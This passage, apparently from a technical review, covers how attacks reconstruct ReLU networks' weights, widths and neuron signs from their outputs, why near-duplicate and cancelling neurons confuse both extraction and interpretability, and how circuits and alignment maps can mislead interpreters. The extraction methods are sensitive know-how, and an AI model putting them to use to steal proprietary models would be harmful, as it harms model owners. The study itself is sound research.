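Nearly all these attacks assume that the investigator knows the number of layers and their widths. Shen and colleagues show how to find both for networks that return numerical outputs, and report reconstructing a range of deep networks. They guess the current layer's width and try to recover the next layer. If the guess is too high, each neuron in the next layer comes out with one zero weight for every neuron that does not exist. For example, if the layer has three neurons and the guess is five, the last two weights are zero. A second method uses the exact sign test, which gives a consistent answer only if the guessed width is right.

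In *Extraction meets Distillation*, Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026) start with a network that an attack has only partly recovered. They keep the recovered weight directions in a new network and train the rest of it on the original's labels. For two CIFAR-10 networks, the new networks agreed with the originals on 56 and 58 per cent of inputs, more than networks trained on labels alone.

The experiments used the original network's gradients, hidden activations and true weights, so the attack was not black-box. Even with this information, it found no neurons in the deepest hidden layer of the largest synthetic ReLU network, compared with 51 to 57 in a leaky ReLU network of the same shape. This may be because a leaky ReLU never blocks a signal completely, but the attack did not do better on leaky ReLU networks for every architecture and layer.

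When Biswas and colleagues stopped using the true weights to find the neurons' signs, they got fewer signs right, but the final networks still agreed closely with the originals. On the two smallest synthetic networks, agreement was between 98.9 and 99.9 per cent. Training had compensated for the neurons with the wrong sign, so high agreement was not evidence that the weights were right.

### Numerical precision and close neurons

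An attack measures slopes by comparing the outputs at nearby inputs, and rounding limits how close those inputs can be. Between 1 and 2, neighbouring 16-bit numbers are about 0.001 apart, so rounding the outputs can alone cause an error of 0.2 in a slope measured over a distance of 0.005. With 64-bit numbers, the error is below 10⁻¹³. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) gives the need for high precision as one reason why these attacks do not apply to its own larger convolutional networks, which use 16-bit arithmetic.

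In *Beyond Scalar Probes*, Abad, Carlet and colleagues (2026) reduce the effect of rounding by using all of a network's outputs. If a network has ten outputs, a neuron has ten output weights, and the gradient of each output jumps by a multiple of the same input weights w. Rounding disturbs each jump differently, so fitting a single direction to all ten gives a better estimate of the direction of w than using one. Using all ten outputs requires no extra queries. They report more accurate weights than with one output, particularly in 32-bit arithmetic.

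If two kinks are closer together than the distance over which an attack measures slopes, they look like one. The attack then finds only the merged neuron, as the line search does for networks with one hidden layer. For the pair σ(x₁ + 0.01x₂) + σ(x₁ − 0.01x₂), the merged neuron is σ(2x₁). To find both neurons, the attack must measure the gradient in the wedge between the kinks. When x₂ is positive, this gradient is (1, 0.01), and a measurement error of 0.2 would hide the second component, which distinguishes the two neurons.

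If the investigator can use any input, tilted kinks are easier to separate further out, and these two are 1 apart at x₂ = 50. Parallel kinks with a small offset stay equally close everywhere. Several outputs could also help, because two neurons with different output weights produce a matrix whose rows do not all point the same way. But if one of the neurons above feeds one output and the other feeds a second, the rows are (1, 0.01) and (1, −0.01). The rows differ only in their second component, which is a hundredth the size of the first, and fitting a single direction to both rows discards this evidence of two neurons.

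Close neurons can also give the wrong sign, even when the attack has found both kinks. Consider the cancelling pair

σ(x) − σ(x + 0.01)

and suppose we want the sign of the first neuron, which switches on at x = 0. Just to the right, both neurons are on and their slopes cancel, so the output does not change. Just to the left, only the second neuron is on and the slope is −1. The statistical test compares the two changes and concludes that the first neuron is active on the left, which is wrong. Repeating the test at other points on the kink would give the same answer. If both output weights were positive, the slopes would be 1 on the left and 2 on the right, and the test would be correct.

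Foerster and colleagues measured this effect for two neurons whose signs were hard to recover, in an MNIST network with eight hidden layers of width 32. The test had high confidence in the wrong sign when they moved a neuron's weights towards those of its nearest neighbours, and in the right sign when they moved the weights away. Across their networks, testing more than about 25 points per neuron mostly failed to correct further signs.

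The labels-only sign test has a similar weakness. Ito and colleagues note that training can make the weight vectors of many neurons in a layer point in similar directions. The gradient then varies along a neuron's weight vector even when that neuron is off, which makes its on and off sides harder to tell apart. They correct for this by giving less weight to directions that many neurons share.

These results concern signs, and Foerster and colleagues' experiment does not measure how often an attack mistakes two kinks for one, or how close the kinks must be for this to happen. A complete and correct reconstruction, such as that of a small MNIST network, shows only that no two kinks in that network were too close for the attack to separate.

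## Whether training produces nearly identical neurons

Two neurons with random weights have probability zero of coinciding exactly, but with few inputs they can be close by chance. Among 100 random directions in the plane, the closest two are typically about 0.04 degrees apart. With 784 inputs, nearly all pairs of random directions are within about 6 degrees of perpendicular. But trained weights aren't random, and training can bring neurons together whatever the number of inputs. A single neuron could replace some of the resulting pairs, which are duplicates, but not others, which are cancelling pairs.

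### Lines of equal error

Replacing one neuron of a trained network, 5σ(z), with two neurons, such as 2σ(z) + 3σ(z) or 8σ(z) − 3σ(z), does not change the function the network computes. *A Geometric Characterization of the Stationary Plateau for Two-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) calls this neuron splitting. The possible splits form a straight line in weight space, along which the training error is therefore constant. Fukumizu and Amari proved in 2000 that if the gradient of the error is zero for the original network, it is zero everywhere on this line.

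A zero gradient doesn't guarantee that training will stop there. At a saddle point, the error falls if the weights move off the line in the right direction, so training eventually leaves. For a smooth activation function and a single output, Fukumizu and Amari's test uses a matrix, the average over the data of

e · s · σ″(w·x) · xxᵀ

where e is the rate at which the error changes with the network's output, and σ″ is the curvature of the activation function. Part of the line consists of stable minima only if this matrix is positive definite or negative definite, meaning that its effect has the same sign in every direction.

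In the same paper that derives the limit of a cancelling pair, Martinelli and colleagues measured how often training ends on such a line. They trained networks with two inputs, one to five hidden neurons and no biases on a version of the Rosenbrock function, a standard test function for optimisation methods. For each width, they followed the gradient from between 100 and 1,600 random starting points until it was practically zero. Between 10 and 30 per cent of the runs ended with duplicated neurons. These networks computed the same functions as some smaller networks, so they had exactly the same error.

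Adding biases almost eliminated the duplicates. A bias adds a row and a column to the matrix, and so another direction in which the sign can differ. Petzka and Sminchisescu argued in 2021 that stable stretches are also very unlikely in networks with several outputs or several hidden layers.

These experiments used the smooth function g from the Expand-and-Cluster experiments. For ReLU, the matrix test is uninformative on a typical finite data set, because σ″ is zero everywhere except at the kink. ReLU duplicates can also move apart without changing the error. For instance, σ(x₁) + σ(x₁) can become σ(x₁ + 0.1x₂) + σ(x₁ − 0.1x₂) if no data lie in the wedge between the new kinks. The line of equal error is then part of a larger flat region, most of which contains no exact duplicates.

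Lines of equal error can join into longer paths. Farrugia-Roberts studied this for tanh networks with one hidden layer. Such a network is reducible if a neuron has zero output weight or zero input weights, or if two neurons have the same input weights and bias, possibly with all the signs reversed. He proved that a path of straight segments connects any two reducible networks of the same size that compute the same function, and that every network on the path computes that function.

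If a neuron has zero output weight, its input weights can change freely. It can therefore become a copy of another neuron and gradually take over that neuron's output weight, which leaves the other neuron's input weights free to change. This lets two neurons swap places by using a third as temporary storage. If at least half of the neurons are surplus, seven segments are always enough. The same method works for ReLU. The first three conditions for reducibility also carry over, up to positive scaling, but the fourth does not, because reversing a ReLU neuron leaves a linear term.

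### Channels to infinity

Martinelli and colleagues also started training from points slightly off a line of equal error. Some runs ended in ordinary minima, but in others the weights began to move almost parallel to the line and never stopped. In those runs, the input weights of two neurons converged while their output weights kept growing in magnitude, with opposite signs. They call such a route a channel to infinity. The two neurons form a cancelling pair that approaches a gated linear unit.

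To find out whether ordinary training also enters these channels, they trained 4,420 networks with biases from random starting weights. The networks had between 2 and 16 inputs, and most had one hidden layer of between 2 and 16 neurons. The targets were versions of the Rosenbrock function and random functions of adjustable roughness. A network counted as being in a channel if it met three criteria:

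- The overall size of its weights exceeded 1,000.
- At least two neurons had input weights, including the bias, within a cosine distance of 0.001, or about 2.6 degrees.
- More than 90 per cent of the remaining movement was in the directions that make up the channel.

Martinelli and colleagues report that training had a substantial probability of reaching a channel for every target, and a higher one for rougher targets. They found almost no exact duplicates. Networks in channels had training errors similar to those of networks in ordinary minima. In deeper networks, channels appeared in every hidden layer, and some involved three or more neurons. In small networks like these, two neurons with nearly identical input weights are therefore more likely to be a cancelling pair than duplicates, and merging a cancelling pair would change the function.

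Training doesn't get far along a channel because the slope of the error along it shrinks like ε³, where ε is half the distance between the two input weight vectors. Even with a precise solver and small networks, Martinelli and colleagues never reached values of 1/ε above a few hundred. Ordinary gradient descent stops sooner because the error surface becomes steeper across the channel, in proportion to 1/ε², until steps of a fixed size overshoot. The smallest ε gradient descent can reach is proportional to the square root of the learning rate, so a learning rate a hundred times smaller brings the neurons only ten times closer. The stopping point looks like a flat minimum with finite weights.

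### Do ReLU networks have channels?

Martinelli and colleagues used softplus as the activation function in their main channel experiments, and also found channels with other smooth functions. For ReLU, their appendix gives an example with two inputs and two hidden neurons, assuming unlimited Gaussian data. The target is x₂ where x₁ is positive and 0 elsewhere. This target is exactly the limit of a cancelling pair, so the example shows that ReLU channels exist but not how often training would find one. Martinelli and colleagues note that with finite data, the kink of the ReLU can create cusps in the error surface where training gets stuck.

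Finite data also limit what a ReLU pair can gain by moving further along a channel. The cancelling pair from earlier,

(1/θ)[σ(x₁ + θx₂) − σ(x₁)],

differs from its limit only between its kinks. Once no data points lie there, making θ smaller no longer reduces the error. With 1,000 Gaussian inputs, the expected number of points between the kinks falls to one at θ ≈ 0.003. Training would therefore gain little from output weights much above 300. A softplus pair has no such stopping point because its gate opens gradually, so its output on the data continues to change as the neurons converge.

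### Condensation from small initial weights

Neurons can also gather in groups early in training, when the network has learned very little. Researchers use the term "condensation" for the gathering of input weights and biases around a few directions, and "early alignment" for its first phase. *Weight Decay and Neuron Condensation* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) cites Maennel, Bousquet and Gelly (2018) on how small initial weights lead to condensation, and Luo and colleagues (2021) on how the outcome depends on the initial scale. ReLU neurons that share a direction are duplicates up to scaling, but tanh neurons are duplicates only if their weight vectors also have the same length.

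*Compressive Sensing* (2026) explains the main idea behind the analysis. If the initial weights are small, the network's outputs are close to zero, so the error at each data point is approximately the target value with its sign reversed. This approximation doesn't depend on the other neurons, so each neuron moves almost as if it were alone. For a neuron with weights w, let D be the average of y·x over all data points, where x is the input, y is the target value, and points where the neuron is off count as zero. Then w turns towards D if the neuron's output weight is positive and away from D if it is negative. For example, if the inputs (2, 1) and (1, 2) both have the target 1, every neuron that is on at both points and has a positive output weight turns towards the diagonal (1, 1).

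How fast a neuron turns depends on the ratio of its output weight to its input weights, not on their overall size. But the weights take longer to grow large enough to affect the outputs when they start smaller, in proportion to the logarithm of one over their initial size. Smaller initial weights therefore give the neurons more time to align. *An overview of condensation phenomenon in deep learning* (2025) shows this effect with 1,000 tanh neurons that learn the function tanh(x). By the end of training, the neurons have gathered around two opposite directions, more tightly when the initial weights are smaller.

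*Early Neuron Alignment in Two-layer ReLU Networks with Small Initialization* (2023) describes a classifier with two inputs and 50 ReLU neurons, whose initial weights have a standard deviation of one millionth. The positive neurons align with one direction and the negative neurons with another, except for some that output zero at every data point. The weights grow and the error falls only after this alignment. The trained first layer is approximately low-rank, meaning nearly all its weight vectors are combinations of a few directions.

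According to Xu and colleagues, Boursier and Flammarion treat more general data in *Early alignment in two-layer networks training is a two-edged sword* (2024). In *Simplicity bias and optimization threshold in two-layer ReLU networks* (2024), Boursier and Flammarion consider a linear target with added noise. They prove that with enough data and small enough initial weights, the positive neurons very probably all align with one direction and the negative neurons with its opposite. Up to scaling, the two groups then sum to σ(z) − σ(−z) = z, which is linear.

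These results all concern networks with one hidden layer. According to *Compressive Sensing*, the extension to deeper ReLU networks seems to be "widely open".

### When aligned neurons separate

The approximation behind early alignment fails once the network's outputs are no longer small. The network's error then depends on all the neurons, and the directions they turn towards can change. The equations that Xu and colleagues derive for networks with one input suggest when a group of aligned neurons will stay aligned.

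Consider two neurons whose output weights have the same sign, and suppose that each neuron's output weight is as large as the length of its vector (w, b). Let A be the product of these two sizes, which measures the neuron's contribution, and let δ be the small angle between the two vectors. While both neurons are on at the same data points, and without weight decay, the equations give

A · δ² = constant

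If the neurons' contributions grow a millionfold, the angle between them shrinks a thousandfold. Two such neurons can therefore separate only if their contributions shrink or a data point comes between their kinks. The error at that point then affects only one of the neurons, which can pull them apart. Exact duplicates with equal weights receive identical updates and never separate without noise that affects them differently, such as dropout.

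Training may not separate neurons even if the target needs more directions. For example, some of Sandbrink and colleagues' two-neuron students settled on a single teacher neuron. With finite data, many students also failed when the teacher's output weights had the same sign, although the idealised model predicts success in that case.

### Weight decay

Large initial weights normally prevent condensation, because the network fits the data before its neurons have turned far. Xu and colleagues show that condensation can still happen later if training includes weight decay, which penalises the sum of the squared weights. Their main experiment trains a network with one input and 200 ReLU neurons on four data points from a target function with two kinks. By epoch 447 the network fits the data, but its neurons point in widely scattered directions. The neurons' contributions then shrink until about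 epoch 16,000. By epoch 80,000 the neurons form tight groups, and the network's function is close to the target, even between the data points.

Weight decay shrinks all of a neuron's input weights and its bias by the same factor, so it does not turn the neuron directly. But it keeps the network from fitting the data perfectly, and the small remaining error turns the neurons. For each direction, Xu and colleagues calculate the average product of this error and the output of a neuron that points that way. Positive neurons turn towards local minima of this quantity, and negative neurons towards local maxima. For n data points, there are at most 4n of these minima and maxima in total. If a minimum moves slowly enough, the angles between the positive neurons near it shrink exponentially.

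The size of the penalty helps to explain why weight decay leads to duplicates. Rescaling a neuron to balance its input and output weights minimises its penalty, which is then proportional to |s|·‖w‖, with the bias counted as part of w. Splitting 5σ(z) into 2σ(z) + 3σ(z) leaves the total penalty unchanged, so weight decay does not remove duplicates. But it does favour merging nearly parallel neurons when no data lie between their kinks, because the merged neuron gives the same outputs on the data at a slightly lower penalty. For example, if two unit vectors u and v meet at an angle of 0.1 radians, |s|·‖w‖ totals 2 for σ(u·x) + σ(v·x) and 1.9975 for σ((u + v)·x).

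For cancelling pairs, the penalty works in the opposite direction. Suppose a network without biases must output 2, −2 and 0 at the inputs (3, 1), (3, −1) and (−3, 0). The pair

(1/θ)[σ(x₁ + θx₂) − σ(x₁ − θx₂)]

does so exactly for any θ between 0 and 3. The total is 20.1 for θ = 0.1, 2.83 for θ = 1 and 2.11 for θ = 3. Without weight decay, the training error is zero for all these networks, so nothing in it favours one over another. With weight decay, the best of the three has neurons that point more than 140 degrees apart.

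Martinelli and colleagues likewise note that penalising large weights stops training partway along a channel. The remaining pair of neurons can still approximate a gated linear unit, so a small amount of weight decay does not rule out cancelling pairs.

Condensed groups don't necessarily correspond to the neurons of the target function. With other targets, Xu and colleagues found more groups than the target had directions, and they did not prove that the groups' directions match the target's. Merging each group can produce a smaller network with the same outputs on the data, but it may not be the network that generated the data.

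### Measuring closeness in larger networks

Counting the near-duplicates in a trained network is harder than checking for exact ones. *Proximity to Losslessly Compressible Parameters* (Farrugia-Roberts, 2023) defines the rank of a tanh network with one hidden layer as the smallest number of hidden neurons that can compute the same function. The proximate rank is the lowest rank among networks whose weights and biases each differ from the original's by at most a small amount ε. The paper gives efficient algorithms for computing the rank and bounding the proximate rank. But finding a tight bound is NP-complete, so no known algorithm does it in polynomial time for every network.

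Deciding which neurons to group is already difficult. With one input, each neuron is a point in the plane, given by its input weight and its bias. Changing these by at most ε can make a group of neurons coincide only if the group fits into a square of side 2ε. Suppose ε = 1 and four neurons have the same bias and input weights 1, 2.5, 4 and 5.5. Pairing the first two and the last two gives two groups. Pairing the middle two gives three, because neither outer neuron fits into a square with both of them. With many points in the plane, a choice that looks good locally can prevent a better grouping elsewhere.

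The distance between raw weights isn't a useful measure of how close a ReLU network is to a reducible one. Scaling can bring a neuron's input weights as close to zero as we like without changing the function. A network with a neuron whose input weights are exactly zero is reducible, so scaling alone can place any ReLU network close to a reducible one. A useful measure must fix the scale first or ignore it, as the angle and offset between kinks do. It must also account for the output weights, because of cancelling pairs.

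Researchers have little evidence of this kind from large networks. Martinelli and colleagues point to groups of similar neurons that Chen, Kunin and colleagues observed in large convolutional networks in 2023, but similar input weights alone don't show whether neurons are duplicates or cancelling pairs. Martinelli and colleagues expect large models to contain channels too, but say they are still working on measuring how common these are. Xu and colleagues trained a transformer on a small synthetic task and found that strong weight decay aligned the rows of its first layer's query and key matrices, which help determine how the model combines information from different input positions. These rows aren't ReLU neurons, so their alignment doesn't show how many neurons in a large ReLU network could be merged.

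## What recovered neurons can tell an interpreter

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to describe the algorithm that a trained network carries out. An attacker has to work out the network's weights from its outputs, but these researchers usually have the weights already. They can also record every neuron's activation, and change weights or activations to see how the output responds.

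Interpreters already have the network's weights, so they use identifiability for a different purpose, which is to judge whether a description of the neurons is also a description of the function. If the network is not identifiable, some of its neurons may belong only to one of several ways of writing the same function.

### Three copies of one neuron

Suppose an image classifier contains three copies of the same neuron,

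0.5σ(z) + 0.7σ(z) − 0.2σ(z)

where z is positive if the image contains a vertical edge. Together the copies act as one neuron with output weight 1.0. At z = 2 they contribute 1, 1.4 and −0.4, which add up to 2.

The function contains no suppression, but an interpreter who reads the neurons one at a time will conclude that the first two signal the edge and the third suppresses it. Ablating the third neuron, or switching it off, seems to confirm this, because the output rises from 2 to 2.4. That measurement is correct, but output weights of 1, 0 and 0 would give the same function, and so would 3, −1 and −1. In the experiments with wide students, the starting weights largely determined how the total output weight was split among the copies, so the minus sign may come only from a random starting value.

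Copies of a neuron can also appear to have separate roles when they don't. For example, two copies with output weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) seem to be specialised for the first and second outputs, but together they contribute the same as a single neuron with output weights (1, 1).

### Neurons that only make sense together

Merging would be a mistake for the cancelling pair from earlier, which at θ = 0.1 is

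10σ(x₁ + 0.1x₂) − 10σ(x₁)

Together, the two neurons act almost as a gated linear unit, which passes x₂ on when x₁ is positive. At the input (2, 1), for example, they contribute 21 and −20, which sum to 1, the value of x₂. A search for near-duplicates would probably group the neurons, because their input weights have a cosine similarity of 0.995. Their output weights add to zero, so the pair could wrongly appear to do nothing.

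Interpreting the neurons separately gives the wrong account here too. One neuron seems to promote x₁ and the other to suppress it, and neither seems to depend much on x₂. Ablating either one at (2, 1) changes the output by about 20, although their combined output is only 1.

Identifiability doesn't prevent this mistake. The pair has two different kinks, and its vectors s·w are (10, 1) and (−10, 0). No non-empty subset of these sums to zero, so the function determines both neurons, but an interpreter still has to read them as a unit. To tell duplicates from a cancelling pair, the interpreter can compare the group's joint output with the output of the best single neuron that could replace it. The difference is zero for the three copies and large for the pair.

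A facing pair can also form a unit. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a hand-built ReLU network whose first hidden layer contains σ(x₁ − x₂) and σ(x₂ − x₁). The paper matches the two neurons jointly to the statement "x₁ equals x₂", which is true exactly when their activations are equal. Neither neuron is enough by itself. For example, the first is off at (0, 1) even though the inputs differ.

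### What unique neurons would settle

The main argument for recovering a network's irreducible form is that it would give explanations something definite to refer to. Two researchers could examine different networks that compute the same function, find the same neurons, and check each other's claims about them. Expand-and-Cluster similarly keeps the neurons that recur across student networks. An irreducible form also contains no inert neurons and no copies with misleading signs.

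One objection is that ReLU networks often have no single irreducible form. Three neurons can reverse together, a facing pair can slide, and always-on neurons in deeper networks can mix, all without changing the function. In these cases an interpreter can still describe what all the forms share, such as the positions of the visible kinks, but not which way every neuron faces.

The irreducible form may also be the wrong thing to explain, because it describes the function, and an interpreter may want to know how a particular network will respond to damage, pruning or further training. Those responses depend on the three separate copies. Switching off the second one removes 70 per cent of the group's output, which an interpreter could not predict from the merged neuron.

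Even unique weights do not give a neuron a unique meaning, because the same weights can be described as different logical steps. For example, the network σ(A − B) + σ(B − A), where A and B are either 0 or 1, computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of A and B is true. The first neuron is on only when A is 1 and B is 0, so we can label it "A and not B" and label the second "B and not A". XOR is then true if either statement is true. But if we treat a neuron's off state as "true", the labels become "A implies B" and "B implies A", and XOR is true unless both hold.

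The choice of inputs adds another ambiguity. The network σ(A + B) − 2σ(A + B − 1) also computes XOR on the four possible inputs, but it returns 1 at (½, ½), where the previous network returns 0. Knowing the whole function would distinguish the two networks, but an explanation that only has to account for the four inputs could describe either one. Similarly, merging neurons could be harmless on those inputs but change the output elsewhere.

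### Counting the explanations of an XOR network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues tested whether the usual standards of mechanistic interpretability single out one explanation. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR on inputs of 0 and 1 with added random noise. The network was small enough for them to list every candidate explanation instead of searching for a good one.

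Méloux and colleagues define an explanation as an algorithm and a place in the network where it runs. Researchers usually start with one or the other. Those who start with the place look for a circuit, a part of the network that reproduces the whole network's behaviour on its own. Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that made no errors. They then looked for ways to assign logic gates to each circuit's neurons so that the activations always matched the gates' values. On average, a circuit had about 536 such interpretations.

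Researchers who start with the algorithm look for neurons that behave like its intermediate steps. The test is an interchange intervention. It runs the network on one input, replaces the activations of the chosen neurons with those from a second input, and checks whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Méloux and colleagues tried two algorithms:

- (A OR B) AND (A NAND B), where NAND is true unless both inputs are true
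- (A AND NOT B) OR (B AND NOT A)

Both algorithms passed perfectly on more than one group of neurons, with 159 perfect matches in total. The two algorithms are different procedures. When A and B are both 1, the intermediate values are 1 and 0 in the first algorithm and 0 and 0 in the second. Only the first algorithm's intermediate values distinguish (0, 0) from (1, 1).

Duplicate neurons can cause some of this multiplicity. Suppose a network contains two copies of 0.6σ(A − B) and two of 0.6σ(B − A), and outputs "true" if their sum exceeds 0.5. One copy of each is enough for a correct output, so we can keep the first, the second or both copies of each neuron, which gives nine error-free circuits. Merging the copies leaves a single circuit, but its two neurons still have the alternative labels described above, so its interpretation is still not unique.

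The problem seems to extend beyond very small networks. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), the number of valid explanations in these experiments grew dramatically with network size.

Many phenomena have several compatible explanations, for instance at different levels of detail. Méloux and colleagues tried to exclude this harmless variety by fixing both the behaviour to explain and the standards for explaining it. They leave open whether an explanation must be unique. Someone who only wants to predict or control a network may accept any explanation that lets them do so, but understanding the network may require stricter standards, or a single explanation that passes several different tests.

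Later studies differ on how much the multiplicity matters. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* finds it in language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. Varying the kind of input while keeping the task the same produced circuits that differed in structure but were functionally interchangeable. On this view, they are versions of one mechanism. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) accepts that explanations need not be unique and measures how this affects someone who has to file an explanation with a regulator. It varies seven of the analyst's choices, and the resulting circuits were not functionally interchangeable. Both results could be right because the studies vary different things, but an analyst can't assume that two circuits for the same behaviour are equivalent without testing them.

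### When any network matches any algorithm

Méloux and colleagues looked for an algorithm's variables in groups of neurons. Most current methods search more widely, because a variable may be spread across many neurons. These methods first apply an alignment map, an invertible function that turns a layer's activations into new coordinates. For example, a rotation can turn h₁ and h₂ into (h₁ + h₂)/√2 and (h₁ − h₂)/√2. The interchange intervention then replaces one of the new coordinates, and the inverse map converts the result back into activations.

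Geiger and colleagues describe a network that had learned to judge whether two pairs of objects showed the same relation, meaning that both pairs matched or both differed. An earlier study found no groups of neurons that corresponded to the steps of the obvious algorithm, but rotating the hidden layer revealed those steps. So even if a network's neurons are uniquely determined, the variables of a good explanation may not correspond to neurons.

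Allowing every possible alignment map makes the test worthless. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that any network that solves a task then matches any algorithm for the task perfectly, under the following assumptions:

- The possible inputs form a list, finite or infinite, as digital texts and images do.
- In every layer, different inputs produce different activations.
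- In every layer, there are activations that lead to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps.

The theorem holds because the map itself can perform the algorithm's computation. The activations still determine the input, so a complicated enough map can recover the input, calculate the algorithm's variable from it and store the result as one of the new coordinates. After an intervention, the inverse map can produce activations that lead to the output the algorithm requires.

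ReLU networks can violate the second assumption. In the two-neuron network from the introduction, 2σ(x₁) − σ(x₁ + x₂ − 1), both neurons are off at (−1, 0) and at (−2, 0), so the hidden layer's output is the same for both inputs. Sutter and colleagues show that transformers with random initial weights almost surely satisfy the assumption if we ignore rounding.

Their experiments show that training can find such maps in practice, even for networks that cannot do the task. They measured how often the network's output matched the algorithm's after an intervention. On the task with two pairs, linear maps did much worse in the third layer than in earlier ones, while non-linear maps were almost perfect in every layer. With the most complex map, even a network with random weights scored over 80 per cent.

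They also tested Pythia language models on completing sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". Only the models with 160 and 410 million parameters learned to do this, but non-linear maps matched the algorithm perfectly to untrained models of every size. The largest model began to solve the task after about 3,000 training steps, yet an eight-layer map gave nearly perfect scores throughout training, even before the model had learned anything. The scores of linear maps followed the model's ability much more closely.

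The theorem guarantees only that a map exists, and Sutter and colleagues compare the map in their proof to extreme overfitting. The learned map failed on test sentences containing names that had not appeared in training. Sutter and colleagues advise using linear maps if there is reason to think the network represents the relevant information linearly. Otherwise, researchers have to balance the map's complexity against its accuracy, and there is no agreed way to do so.

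Geiger and colleagues reply that a network implements an algorithm only relative to a class of permitted maps, and that the purpose of the explanation should guide the choice of class. They argue that generalisation and prediction are the most useful tests. This removes the paradox, but it leaves a claim about what a network computes incomplete until the researcher has stated and defended the permitted maps.

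Linear maps can also mislead an interpreter. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine a language model that chooses between "is" and "are" according to whether the subject is singular or plural. They add a neuron that encodes the subject's gender and has no outgoing weights. The neuron cannot affect the output, yet an alignment map can make gender appear to control the verb.

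Suppose the new neuron's activation is −2 for "man" and 2 for "woman", and another direction has the value −1 for singular subjects and produces the verb "are" whenever it is positive. The map combines the two into one feature, their sum, which is −3 for "man" and 1 for "woman". Copying the feature from a "woman" sentence into a "man" sentence raises the sum by 4. The inverse of a rotation divides this increase equally, so each direction rises by 2. The second direction goes from −1 to 1, which changes the verb to "are".

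The added neuron has zero output weight, so the network is reducible. Removing surplus neurons first would prevent this illusion. But Sutter and colleagues report that trained models already contain suitable pairs of directions, one that separates the inputs and another that changes the output. Using linear maps, they found such spurious features in models that handled grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. These directions aren't surplus neurons, so a clean-up like the one for networks with one hidden layer would not remove them.

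*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that even exact agreement between a network and an algorithm under corresponding interventions does not establish where the network represents each of the algorithm's variables. Establishing this requires assigning a separate group of the network's variables to each variable of the algorithm. Identifiable neurons would provide definite candidates for these groups, but the rotated layer shows that they may be the wrong ones.

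### Removing redundancy before interpretation

An interpreter could merge duplicate neurons and delete inert ones before analysing the network, but this still assumes that the remaining neurons are the right units. Parameter decomposition avoids that assumption by searching for units in the weights as a whole. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) argues that the weights are a sensible place to look because training encodes a model's mechanisms there, and because activation-based methods have not produced a standard way to divide a model into reusable mechanisms.

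The first method, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition, treats all the weights as one long list of numbers and splits it into components. It trains the components so that they add up to the original weights, each one is simple, and only a few are needed for any given input. Stochastic Parameter Decomposition uses smaller components, each a matrix of rank 1, meaning all its rows are multiples of a single row. It also learns to predict how much each component matters for a given input.

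These pieces suit duplicates well. The input weights of our three copies form a matrix with three identical rows, which has rank 1. One piece can therefore cover all three neurons, and another can cover their output weights, so the interpreter doesn't have to explain why one copy has a minus sign.

The matrix for the cancelling pair, whose input weights are (1, 0.1) and (1, 0), can be divided in several ways. One division makes each neuron a piece. Another uses one piece that gives both neurons the weights (1, 0.05) and a second piece that adds (0, 0.05) to the first neuron and subtracts it from the second. The first piece then represents the shared gate, and the second represents the dependence on x₂. This second division is more informative, but both divisions add up to the original weights, so the other training goals would have to favour it.

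A third method, Local Loss Landscape Decomposition, breaks down the gradients for individual inputs rather than the weights themselves. Each gradient measures how the output responds to small changes in the weights. Shifting output weight from one copy of a neuron to another doesn't change the output, so the gradients have no component in that direction and the method automatically ignores this redundancy.

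The strongest tests of these methods use toy models whose mechanisms are known in advance. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) reports that its method identified such mechanisms better than the attribution-based one, was less sensitive to its settings, and worked on slightly larger and more complex models.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, applies a further version to a language model. Its pieces must preserve the model's behaviour even when an adversary chooses which supposedly unnecessary pieces to remove. This guards against hidden cancellation. Suppose two pieces contribute 3σ(z) and −3σ(z), and the method labels both as unnecessary. Removing both changes nothing, but an adversary would remove only one and expose the error. But nobody knows a language model's true mechanisms, so researchers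 cannot check the pieces against them as they can in a toy model. Preserving the behaviour under such removals is strong evidence that the pieces are sufficient, and weaker evidence that no other division would pass the same test.

### From small ReLU networks to language models

In any network that sums its neurons' outputs, two neurons that always have the same activation act as one neuron whose output weights are the sum of theirs. Reading such neurons separately can therefore mislead in a language model too. Martinelli and colleagues found cancelling pairs in networks with smooth activation functions as well. But the uniqueness theorems for ReLU networks depend on kinks, which smooth functions don't have, so they don't cover those networks.

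Many current language models use gated neurons, which multiply two functions of the input, g(u·x)·(v·x), where g is an activation function. Reversing the signs of both v and the output weights leaves the neuron's contribution to the output unchanged, so the sign of its activation has no meaning in itself, even without duplicates. A single gated neuron can also approximate a cancelling ReLU pair, which may make such pairs less common in these models, though this is a guess.

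The weights in attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between words, can be changed in even more ways without affecting the output. In its basic form, attention scores two words by taking the dot product of a query vector q and a key vector k. For any invertible matrix M, replacing q with Mq and k with (M⁻¹)ᵀk leaves every score the same. The individual coordinates of queries and keys are therefore not identifiable, although some ways of encoding word position restrict which M works.

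Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, examines whether circuits of gated neurons are unique in small versions of Qwen3, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3. One prompt asks a two-step question about *The Lion King*, with Simba as the intermediate step and Scar as the answer. For each such question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from the first step alone. In most cases the model then answered with the intermediate step. Replacing the activations of 12 random neurons never had this effect.

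Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. For the Lion King question, 4 neurons were enough in Qwen3, 8 in Llama and 7 in Gemma. Where the full group changed the preferred answer, two subsets with no shared neurons could each change it too on 3 of 10 questions for Qwen3, 7 of 10 for Llama and 7 of 8 for Gemma.

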